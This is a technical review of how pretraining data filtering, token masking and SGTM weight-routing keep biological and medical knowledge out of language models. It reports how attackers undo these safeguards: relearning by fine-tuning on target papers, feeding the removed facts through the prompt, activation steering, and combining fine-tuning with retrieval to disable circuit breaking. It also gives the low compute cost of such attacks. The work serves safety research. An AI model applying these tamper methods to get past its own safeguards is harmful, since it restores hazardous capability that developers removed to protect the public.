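The 500 billion pretraining tokens were deduplicated web text. Half of the 50 billion annealing tokens were also web text, about 30% were academic text and encyclopedia articles, and the rest were mostly instructions with answers. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than developers usually do, because the unfiltered model had to know enough biology for filtering to make a measurable difference. The extra science also made it important to filter the annealing data, since text from the last part of training had the strongest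 effect on the final model in the Hubble experiments.

Filtering leaves less text to train on, so the filtered models repeated a little of their data to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model. Shorter training therefore can't explain any difference in the models' knowledge.

### A biology test that rewards guessing

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Experts wrote the questions, which are mostly about viruses and how scientists study and modify them. The test measures factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need from a model.

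Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the test's questions right, and three language models that saw only the answer choices, without the questions, got between 50% and 55%. A model with no target knowledge could therefore score far above the 25% expected from guessing, which would make a filter that worked perfectly look like a partial failure.

The researchers made two versions that resist guessing. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the four options together. Instead, the researchers calculate how probable the model finds each answer $a$ to the question $q$, averaged over the tokens of the answer so that length doesn't decide the result:

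$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \ln p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}).$$

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Researchers call this a cloze test.

The shortcuts made a large difference. The model with the strong filter got 49% of the 405 discarded questions right, but only 35% of the 868 that remained.

### Scores before any attack

| Model | WMDP-Bio, 868 questions | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
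|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | – |

On the cloze test, both filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may come from shortcuts that the researchers failed to remove, and some from general biology, which can help a model rule out implausible options. The small differences between the two filters mean little, because a score on 868 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

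Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the gap. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both improved by about 2 points on the 868 questions, so the gap stayed about the same.

Filtering barely reduced the model's general knowledge. The weak filter had almost no effect on MMLU and slightly raised the average of the four tests, while the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. In a plain-language account of their work, O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering too little is a more common danger than filtering too much.

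That conclusion is better supported for subjects far from hazardous biology than for those close to it. The researchers tracked harmless biology separately, using high-school and college questions, but they left virology and medical genetics out of that score because those subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio. A broad blocklist would be most likely to damage the model's knowledge of those same subjects. The results therefore show that a filtered model can still handle physics or everyday reasoning, but they are weak evidence that it would be useful to a virologist.

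### Circuit breaking

For comparison, the researchers chose circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers can add to a finished model. It had resisted tampering better than other methods in an earlier benchmark. Wei and colleagues, who call the technique Representation Rerouting, tested it on the Hubble models.

Circuit breaking turns the activations for target text away from their original direction. Using the notation from RMU, with $h$ for the new activations and $h_0$ for the original ones, the loss at one layer is roughly

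$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \max\bigl(0, \cos(h(x), h_0(x))\bigr) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert.$$

The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first term falls to zero once the activations have turned that far. The second term serves the same purpose as RMU's retain loss. O'Brien and colleagues applied this method at six layers using LoRA. They also tried a version with latent adversarial training, which makes the model resistant to an adversary that alters its activations to restore the knowledge.

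Before any tampering, neither circuit breaking nor filtering was clearly better. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio, and filtering gave slightly lower scores on the cloze version. Circuit breaking worked better against prompts that contained 16 solved examples, while filtering worked better on average against prompts that began with a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to produce correct answers.

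### Retraining on the missing papers

Fine-tuning affected the models differently. In the main relearning attack, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on the 24,453 papers that the WMDP-Bio questions came from. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA, and averaged the results.

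The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little fine-tuning. The filtered models also improved, but they were still noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end of the attack. Their relearning budget must therefore be larger than 305 million tokens, though the attack was too short to measure how much larger. Deep Ignorance reports a more than tenfold gain in resistance.

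In a second test, the researchers repeated the procedure with harmless Wikipedia articles in place of the target papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio didn't change. General encyclopedia articles could hardly have taught the models hundreds of specialised facts, so the circuit-broken model must still have had them in its weights. Hu and colleagues found the same kind of recovery after ordinary unlearning. The result also means that a company could disable circuit breaking by accident while adapting a model to its own documents.

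Filtering did worse against one other attack, which altered the model's activations directly. The researchers looked for changes at several layers that made the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then kept those changes in place for the rest of the test. The attack worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze version. They suspect that it taught the models general tricks for choosing between options instead of any biology.

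### How hard was the attack?

The main attack was a severe test in one respect, because it trained the models on the papers behind the questions. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on text that the filter had removed, using about 150 million tokens from 80,000 annealing documents that the classifier had scored highly. The same amount of text from the target papers raised scores more than the removed text did, especially on the cloze version.

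O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with everything the filter removed would probably do better. The blocklist removed about 42 billion tokens from the pretraining data alone, assuming the removed documents were of average length. The main attack used less than 1% of that amount, although much of the removed text was harmless.

In other respects the attack could have been stronger. The main experiments in Deep Ignorance used one learning rate for every model, whereas Rathi and Radford searched for the best rate for each. In attacks on the models trained on false biology documents, raising the learning rate gradually at the start made fine-tuning slightly more successful. The Deep Ignorance researchers tuned their attacks as well as they could but expect that better ones exist.

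The attacks also took little computing power. One ran for about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to fine-tune for 100 steps can easily continue for thousands more. They argue that the main obstacle would be getting good training text, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the price of an attack, because it includes writing the test questions, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database of medical research. A collection of dangerous material could be much harder to assemble, but nobody knows how its quality would affect relearning.

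The researchers call the filtered models tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust because they don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. They hope it will stop people who have little data.

The models' limits add to the uncertainty. They handle only text, had no formal training to follow instructions, and are weaker than other open models of their size. The unfiltered model scored 53% on the full WMDP-Bio test, compared with 67% for OLMo-2 7B and 72% for Llama 3.1 8B. A more capable model might learn more from the same 305 million tokens.

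### When the prompt supplies the facts

An attacker can supply missing knowledge through the prompt instead of training it into the weights, for example by using a search tool to retrieve a paper. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of target papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for someone who could see the abstract.

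The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but came close to the unfiltered model when given them. Filtering had removed the facts, but the models could still understand and use them when the abstracts supplied them. The remaining gap may reflect background knowledge that helps a reader make sense of an abstract.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail the questions even with the answers in the prompt, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of target text whatever its source. The combination also resisted both prompts with solved examples and direct changes to activations better than filtering alone.

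But no model withstood fine-tuning and the abstracts together, probably because fine-tuning disables circuit breaking and the abstracts then supply the information that the filter removed. Each defence makes up for the other's weakness only if the attacker uses one method at a time, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can use both.

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers is in a better position because it controls both fine-tuning and what the model can search. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model's ability to learn from the prompt could even be useful to such a company. It could offer everyone a filtered model and connect the model to a database of the missing papers only for trusted researchers.

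### O'Brien's reassessment

By fall 2026, the paper's lead author had become less confident in its case for filtering. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) worried that the work had painted "a too rosy picture of data filtering" and said that it should have put more effort into showing how filtering fails. O'Brien wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models because attackers can still fine-tune them or supply the filtered-out information in the prompt.

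The paper had already reported both weaknesses, but O'Brien now thinks they matter more. According to a footnote in the 2025 version, a model with a search tool would give an attacker little extra help, since the attacker could use the same tool and read the same papers. O'Brien now attributes that argument to thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025. O'Brien can write code without help, but still gets "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that run experiments around the clock.

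The comparison is persuasive because a person with a stack of virology papers may lack the time or skill to use them, and an agent that can read the papers, plan from them and correct mistakes supplies much of both. Leaving information out of a model's weights therefore gives less protection as the model gets better at using that information when it appears in the prompt.

O'Brien thinks a robust safeguard would have to stop an open model both from learning the target knowledge through fine-tuning and from reasoning about it when it appears in the prompt. No known method does both, and the post describes this as a scientific problem that more spending on existing techniques won't solve. One reply fairly questioned whether any company was treating filtering as a complete solution, but this affects only the post's warning to developers, not the argument about agents.

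### Could a model work out what the filter removed?

A reader replying to O'Brien's announcement of the results argued that a capable model might reconstruct the missing knowledge even if an attacker didn't have the right papers. The model would still know general science, and pieces of the target subject would survive in news reports, fiction and engineering texts. A user could then describe what something should do without naming it, and the model might work out the rest.

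If this is right, better filters won't solve the problem. The reader argued that reconstruction would use the same abilities that make a model useful elsewhere. A developer could prevent reconstruction only by removing whole sciences from the training data or making the model worse at reasoning. The reader conceded that language models had so far been bad at this kind of innovative work, but that point is much weaker in late 2026.

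*Deep Ignorance* offers little evidence on whether a model can work out the knowledge that was filtered from its training data. The filtered models scored at the level of guessing on the cloze test although they were trained on plenty of general biology, which suggests that they could not easily infer the answers. But that test measures only the probability a model assigns to each answer, without letting it reason first. The models were also weak by current standards, and another reader remarked that a model so easily kept from dangerous knowledge can't be very smart.

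The best evidence for the objection comes from Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained models on chess, Othello, strings that represent molecules, artificial bracket languages and web text, and withheld the training signal for particular skills. One chess model that never received explicit training on how to respond to check still ranked the legal responses almost as well as a model that had.

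When Marosi and Antal later trained their models on the withheld data, the models needed only a small fraction of the data an untrained model would need. That fraction fell as the models improved at everything else. Marosi and Antal saw the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model whose training text had excluded one programming language. They conclude that filtering delays a capability, and that better models need less data to acquire it.

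Their control experiment also suggests a limit. The models learned another rule of equal difficulty much more slowly than the withheld skill, so the rest of their training must have helped with that skill in particular, since responding to check in chess follows from how the pieces move, and programming languages share many ideas.

Hazardous biology probably contains both kinds of knowledge. A model can learn much of general laboratory reasoning from neighbouring subjects, as it can with a programming language. But if it has never read about a particular experiment, it can at best make a good guess at the result. Many WMDP-Bio questions are about such results, so a filtered model could keep a low score while becoming much better at the reasoning an attacker would want. A better test would be to give a strong filtered model time to reason, ask it for the target knowledge indirectly, and compare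 its answers with those of an unfiltered model.

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less retraining, as a share of their pretraining compute, to catch up with unfiltered ones. The same filter may therefore protect a much larger model less than it protected the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

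## Filtering tokens instead of documents, and how the effect changes with model size

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* could only keep or drop whole documents. Rathi and Radford filtered out individual medical tokens and compared the results with those of document filtering, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 36 billion tokens for the largest model. They counted diagnosis, treatment, human physiology, virology and medical genetics as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical biochemistry.

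### Why a document is too coarse a unit

Medical content is spread thinly across the web. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than one-tenth medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing the flagged documents therefore discards about one non-medical token for every medical one, and leaves medical sentences in pages about other things.

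Token filtering starts with a classifier that marks each medical token. Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of using the marks. In loss masking, the model reads the text unchanged, but training ignores its predictions of the marked tokens. In token removal, a single placeholder also replaces every marked token before the model reads the text. Here is an invented sentence, with ■ for the placeholder and each word treated as one token:

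| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | After the match Ana took ibuprofen for the swelling and drove home | Every word |
| Loss masking | After the match Ana took ibuprofen for the swelling and drove home | Every word except "ibuprofen for the swelling" |
| Token removal | After the match Ana took ■ ■ ■ ■ and drove home | Every word except the four hidden ones |

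In symbols, let $m_t$ be 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other. Loss masking minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Token removal uses the same loss, with placeholders in $x_{<t}$.

With loss masking, the word "ibuprofen" is still visible when the model predicts "drove home", so training can still teach the model something about what the word means, even though the model is never trained to produce it. Token removal prevents this but leaves holes in the text.

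### Labelling the tokens

Nobody has a large collection of text with every medical token marked, so Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of a few features, chosen from a list of thousands. Many of the features respond to a recognisable subject. The labelling had four steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each of about 16,000 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model.
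2. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the medical descriptions. After dropping descriptions that fitted their features poorly, the researchers had 600 medical features.
3. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above their average).
4. They then marked any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until nothing changed.

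The last step matters because a filter should catch all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used these labels to train a smaller classifier. It combines two 224-million-parameter models, one processing text left to right and the other right to left, because telling whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program may require the words on both sides. A linear classifier takes their combined activations as input.

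On web pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large, which O'Brien and colleagues used for their filter. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain errors.

### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford express the damage to medical knowledge as a compute slowdown, $C_f / C_b$, where $C_f$ is the compute used to train a filtered model and $C_b$ is the smaller amount an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. They estimate $C_b$ from the curve of loss against compute for their unfiltered models, which is close to a power law, $L = aC^{-\alpha}$.

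At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown on medical text was about 30-fold for document filtering and about 7,000-fold for token removal. Because compute grows with the square of model size at 20 tokens per parameter, these slowdowns mean that the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model about as well as one with 22 million.

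A 22-million-parameter model is smaller than any in the main series, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the curve past its data. The measure also magnifies differences in loss. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, a made-up value, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a 19% higher loss, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a 56% higher loss. Token removal clearly did much more than document filtering, but it did not make the model thousands of times worse at medicine in practice.

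Slowdown increased with model size. Filtered models also improved at medicine as they grew, presumably from related text and whatever the filter missed, but they improved more slowly than unfiltered ones. If their loss follows $bC^{-\beta}$ with $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$, setting the two losses equal gives

$$\frac{C_f}{C_b} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C_f^{\,1-\beta/\alpha},$$

which keeps rising with compute.

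Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters when they filtered out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by getting better at general language, which it can learn from other text, while more of a large model's improvement comes from learning facts specific to the subject. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes.

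The trend may have a limit. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses. Filtering would then start to become less effective as models get larger.

### Medical questions, and the cost to biology

The researchers also trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on one of those sets and on the medical part of MMLU. All the filtered models did about equally well on the subjects they were meant to keep. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on subjects less related to medicine.

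Written answers showed a bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4 graded responses to common health questions, and token filtering cut the rate of correct answers by a factor of up to 20. Answers were also about a third as likely to be relevant or coherent. When asked how adults get botulism, the loss-masked model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media. The document-filtered model connected botulism with food but named the wrong bacteria.

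Rathi and Radford conclude that token filtering removes as much medical capability as document filtering while harming other capabilities less. A later rerun by Glarou and Jaggi makes that harder to judge for biology. They applied both filters to models of the same design, as baselines for their own method. They measured how much each filter raised the loss on correct answers to medical and biology questions, compared with an unfiltered model, and how many tokens of medical research articles it took to undo the filtering.

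| Model size | Filter | Rise in loss, medicine | Rise in loss, biology | Tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Document | 1.39 | 0.49 | 0.13 million |
| 113 million | Token removal | 2.39 | 0.80 | 0.16 million |
| 1.03 billion | Document | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| 1.03 billion | Token removal | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |

In every row, the loss on biology rose about a third as much as the loss on medicine. On these questions, token removal looks like a stronger filter than document removal, but not a more selective one. However, Glarou and Jaggi weren't testing selectivity. A fair test would be to strengthen the document filter until it raised the loss on medicine as much as token removal did, then compare how much each filter raised the loss on biology.

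### Relearning medicine

Rathi and Radford measured each model's relearning budget using PubMed articles for both the fine-tuning and the held-out text. They tuned the attack for each model, trying learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 and two settings of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. They also applied RMU unlearning to an unfiltered model, with PubMed as the target text and Project Gutenberg books as the retained text, and then attacked the result.

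At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the removed capability took the fewest training tokens after RMU. It took 1.5 times as many after document filtering, three times as many after loss masking, and 13 times as many after token removal. The RMU model started with about three times the loss of the token-removal model, but most of that difference disappeared within a couple of steps.

Document filtering's lead over RMU is surprisingly small, given how much longer filtering lasted than circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance*, where the filtered models resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. In Glarou and Jaggi's rerun, 0.23 million tokens were enough to restore the capability even after token removal. That is fewer than 40 papers of the length O'Brien and colleagues used.

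Differences in how the experiments measured recovery probably explain much of this. In the medical experiments, the target was the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed before any fine-tuning, and that model had trained on educational web pages. A filtered model can approach that target partly by learning how research articles are written, without learning much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts, where style helps less. The amounts of text measured in the medical experiments are therefore useful for comparing methods, but they probably understate how much an attacker would need to teach a model medicine.

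### Do larger models resist relearning better?

Larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining compute, whichever method Rathi and Radford used. The share fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size. This is consistent with the rising compute slowdown, which describes how little medicine a filtered model knows when training ends. A larger filtered model can know less relative to an unfiltered model of the same size and still learn faster from each new article.

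An attack can need more tokens even as its share of pretraining data falls. In Glarou and Jaggi's rerun, the number of tokens needed to undo token removal rose by almost half from the smallest model to the largest. Pretraining data rose ninefold, so the share fell to about a sixth of its value for the smallest model. Some of the rise in tokens may come from the filter, which removed 15% of tokens from the smaller models' data and 20% from the largest model's. Roland and colleagues gave models of every size the same attack of about half a million tokens, and the larger filtered models recovered less of the removed capability.

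Protein language models, which predict the amino acids in a protein much as a language model predicts words, provide an apparent counterexample. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some of them on data without viral proteins. Filtering also did more damage in larger models here, but the share of pretraining needed to reverse it rose with size instead of falling. Their compute figures imply a share of 0.1 to 0.2% at 150 million parameters and 0.3 to 0.4% at 650 million. The estimate at 3 billion is too imprecise to show whether the rise continued.

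The results conflict partly because the share depends on the amount of pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so the share could fall only if larger models needed fewer tokens to recover. In the medical experiments, larger models also had more pretraining data, so the share could fall even if the number of tokens needed to recover rose. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. The larger models learned faster at each step, but they also had a larger gap to close.

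The absolute cost to an attacker was low in both cases. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the most expensive recovery took 47 to 79 dollars of computing time on an H100, a common data-centre GPU. At the same speed, the attack on Glarou and Jaggi's largest token-filtered model would take about four seconds, not counting the search for a good learning rate. Neither figure includes the effort of finding the data, but data on viral proteins is easy to find because most of the sequences are public.

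### What happens when the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford tested how much filtering depends on its classifier by flipping some of the labels at random. Their best token classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. If its accuracy is $a$ and each label flips with probability $r$, the new error rate is

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a).$$

Flipping one label in ten therefore raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. In models of up to 521 million parameters, a small increase like this made filtering much less effective, but further errors made little difference once the rate was already high. This would fit if a model learns far more from the first examples of a subject than from later ones. But the flips also hid harmless tokens, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of missed medical text.

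Random errors also differ from a real filter's mistakes because they let through scattered words from every part of medicine, while a real classifier is more likely to miss a whole kind of text. Roland and colleagues came closer to a practical problem by leaving half of their training data unlabelled, so a filter had to let that half through. On the removed subjects, the filtered models then performed like an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training. With the same labels, a method that confines each subject to removable parameters lowered this to 60%.

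A weak classifier can still make a good filter if the developer sets a low threshold. For example, in a hypothetical corpus of 100 million medical tokens and 900 million others, an ordinary threshold might leave 20 million medical tokens. A very low one might leave only 1 million, but also remove 450 million harmless tokens. The model then trains on half as much harmless text but only a twentieth as much medical text. A larger model can make up for the lost harmless text because it learns more from each token, but a million medical tokens are too few to teach it much medicine.

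Rathi and Radford found this pattern when they varied the threshold for loss masking in models of up to 521 million parameters. More aggressive filters gave a better combination of high medical loss and low general loss as the models grew, but they also made models of any given size worse at everything. With a low threshold, extra compute can therefore make up for poor labels, but a low threshold won't help with text that the classifier confidently labels harmless.

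The labels also don't have to be made token by token. When Claude labelled whole sentences or documents and every token inherited the label, the resulting filters were only slightly worse. This helps with subjects for which no autoencoder has suitable features. Token classifiers could also improve on poor labels. The researchers trained a larger classifier on labels from one built on a 13-million-parameter model. The larger classifier was more accurate than the smaller one on tokens, but less accurate on documents.

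### Starting the masking late

To test whether filtering only the later part of pretraining is enough, Rathi and Radford switched on loss masking at different points in the run, again in models of up to 521 million parameters. Starting 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective, as measured by compute slowdown.

This seems to conflict with the Hubble experiments, where text that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no measurable trace. Those experiments tested memory of particular documents, which nothing later in the corpus repeated. But after a model has learned the basics of medicine, training on biology text continues to reinforce related skills, and with loss masking the medical words also still appear in the model's input. Early exposure may therefore matter more for a broad subject than for a single document. This explanation is tentative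 because the two experiments used different measures.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

The answer about botulism shows a practical drawback of filtering, which is that a model may still answer questions about a subject it knows nothing about. A developer would want the model to refuse instead, and one might expect refusal to be harder to teach when the model has never seen the subject.

Rathi and Radford trained chat versions of their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer general requests normally, then tested each model on new examples of both. They repeated the training with three random seeds. The token-removal model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of general requests. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered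 model generalized poorly, refusing general requests almost as often as health questions.

Their explanation is that the token-removal model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It has rarely seen "ibuprofen", so the word stands out. A document-filtered model has seen many medical words in the pages the filter kept, so the distinction would be less clear. Studies have found that filtering toxic text makes models worse at recognising toxicity. This seems to conflict with the explanation, but the words in insults usually appear in harmless contexts too, so filtering would not make them unfamiliar. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also distinguishes the two cases, judging that filtering out a whole science is more durable than filtering out a tendency such as toxicity.

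The same explanation implies a limit on what a developer can teach the model afterwards. In a test on 61-million-parameter models, linear classifiers separated medical text from other text about as well using a token-filtered model's activations as using an unfiltered model's. They were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train a token-filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about infections while still answering questions about neurology.

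## Confining unwanted knowledge to parameters that can be deleted: SGTM

If a filter misses a passage, the model can store what it learns from that passage anywhere in its weights. Another approach keeps the unwanted text in the training data and controls which weights that text can change. If most of what a model knows about virology is in one small group of weights, the developer can delete that group after training.

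Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general technique. After a model predicts a token, training works backwards through the network to calculate how each part affected the loss. Gradient routing multiplies this backward signal by a mask that depends on the text. If the output of unit $v$ feeds into units $u$, the masked signal at $v$ is

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

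Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 stops the network from learning anything from the text through that connection. The mask applies only during the backward pass, so it doesn't affect how the model computes its predictions during training.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They targeted the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the data. They added new neurons to some layers, directed what the model learned from selected tokens in those stories into the new neurons, and then deleted them. A short round of fine-tuning on other stories repaired the damage caused by the deletion. When only some of the target stories were labelled, the method worked better than filtering out the labelled ones. They also applied it to a 700-million-parameter model.

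### How SGTM trains a model

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block of hidden units called an MLP, which processes each token separately. SGTM reserves a few of both for the target domain:

1. Before training, choose the designated weights. In the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model, these belong to one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every layer. They come to about 4 million weights, less than 2% of the model.
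2. Divide the text into labelled target text, labelled retained text and unlabelled text.
3. On labelled target text, run the model normally and calculate all the gradients. Then set the gradients of the main weights to zero, so that only the designated weights change.
4. On labelled retained text, set the designated weights to zero while the model reads and predicts. Only the main weights change.
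5. On unlabelled text, train the whole model normally.
6. After training, set the designated weights to zero permanently.

Suppose ordinary training on each of three Wikipedia articles would raise one main weight by 0.03 and one designated weight by 0.02. These numbers and the labels are invented.

| Article | Label | Designated weights during reading | Change to main weight | Change to designated weight |
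|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrion | Biology | Active | 0 | +0.02 |
| Treaty of Utrecht | Retained | Set to zero | +0.03 | 0 |
| Louis Pasteur | None | Active | +0.03 | +0.02 |

The actual step on the treaty article would differ slightly from 0.03, because the model has to predict the text without its designated weights. The fourth step is meant to train the model to do this. Without that training, the main weights could come to depend on the designated ones, and deleting those would damage the whole model.

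Cloud and colleagues masked the signal as it passed through the activations, which also distorts the gradients of earlier layers. Their method also let target text change some of the remaining weights. SGTM instead calculates ordinary gradients first and then discards the unwanted ones. In the Wikipedia experiment, Cloud and colleagues' version ended up about where a filtered model was after a fifth of its training.

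### Absorption

The Pasteur article can change both groups of weights, so SGTM would fail if the biology in it went mostly into the main weights. Cloud and colleagues found that this tends not to happen, and called the effect absorption. In one experiment, they reserved a single number in a model's activations for the token "California". After training, that number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not treated those tokens specially.

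The likely reason is that the split reinforces itself. The gradient for a weight leading out of a hidden unit is the unit's activation $a$ multiplied by the error signal $\delta$ at the other end:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = a\,\delta.$$

Labelled biology articles train the designated units to respond to biology. When an unlabelled article mentions microbes, those units are already active, so their outgoing weights receive large updates.

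Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. They gave it new stories without masking and measured the size of the gradient relative to that of the weights, $\lVert\nabla_\theta\rVert / \lVert\theta\rVert$. Spanish stories mostly updated the designated weights, and English stories the main ones.

The evidence is less clear for the main weights, which received updates of similar size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. The measure is also relative, so a modest change to the much larger set of main weights could still store a lot of Spanish. Because this model had trained with perfect labels, the test shows that an established split continues to direct text to the right weights, but it does not show that the split forms equally well when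 many labels are missing.

### Spanish stories with missing labels

To test the effect of missing labels directly, Shilov and colleagues trained 64-million-parameter models on 466 million tokens of English stories and 718 million tokens of Spanish translations. They moved a growing share of the Spanish into the unlabelled text, as if a classifier had missed it. For comparison, they trained a model on filtered data, which included the same missed Spanish but none of the labelled Spanish.

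Filtering became much less effective when even a little Spanish got through, while SGTM's effectiveness declined slowly. At every non-zero error rate, SGTM left the model worse at Spanish than filtering did. When 1% of the Spanish was missed, the SGTM model's loss on Spanish almost matched that of a perfectly filtered model. SGTM also weakened the model's English, to about the level that the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

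They also measured leakage, the share of the missed text that effectively reached the main weights. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million missed tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

For a filtered model, leakage is 100% by definition. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% until more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage fell steadily as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

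This trend is encouraging because larger models can learn more from whatever a filter misses. But the larger models were also trained on more text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of model size and training data. The leakage figures may also be too low. Deleting weights can make some words extremely improbable, which raises the loss even if the model still has the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other results by adjusting the score of each token in the vocabulary, but not here. Spanish, like Korean, is also easy to separate from English.

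### Biology in Wikipedia

The larger experiment used 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which biology articles made up 3.7%. An existing Wikipedia classifier assigned each article to one topic, so articles classified under other topics, such as medicine or people, still contained plenty of biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

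The first three columns below show how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. A negative figure means it would have needed more. The last column gives the number of biology tokens needed to restore the unrestricted model's loss.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge | Relearning budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
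| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million |

Elsewhere, Shilov and colleagues put SGTM's penalty on general knowledge at 6% relative to an unrestricted model. The penalty is larger relative to the filtered models, which did better than the unrestricted model on general knowledge because the compute saved on biology was used to train them on other articles.

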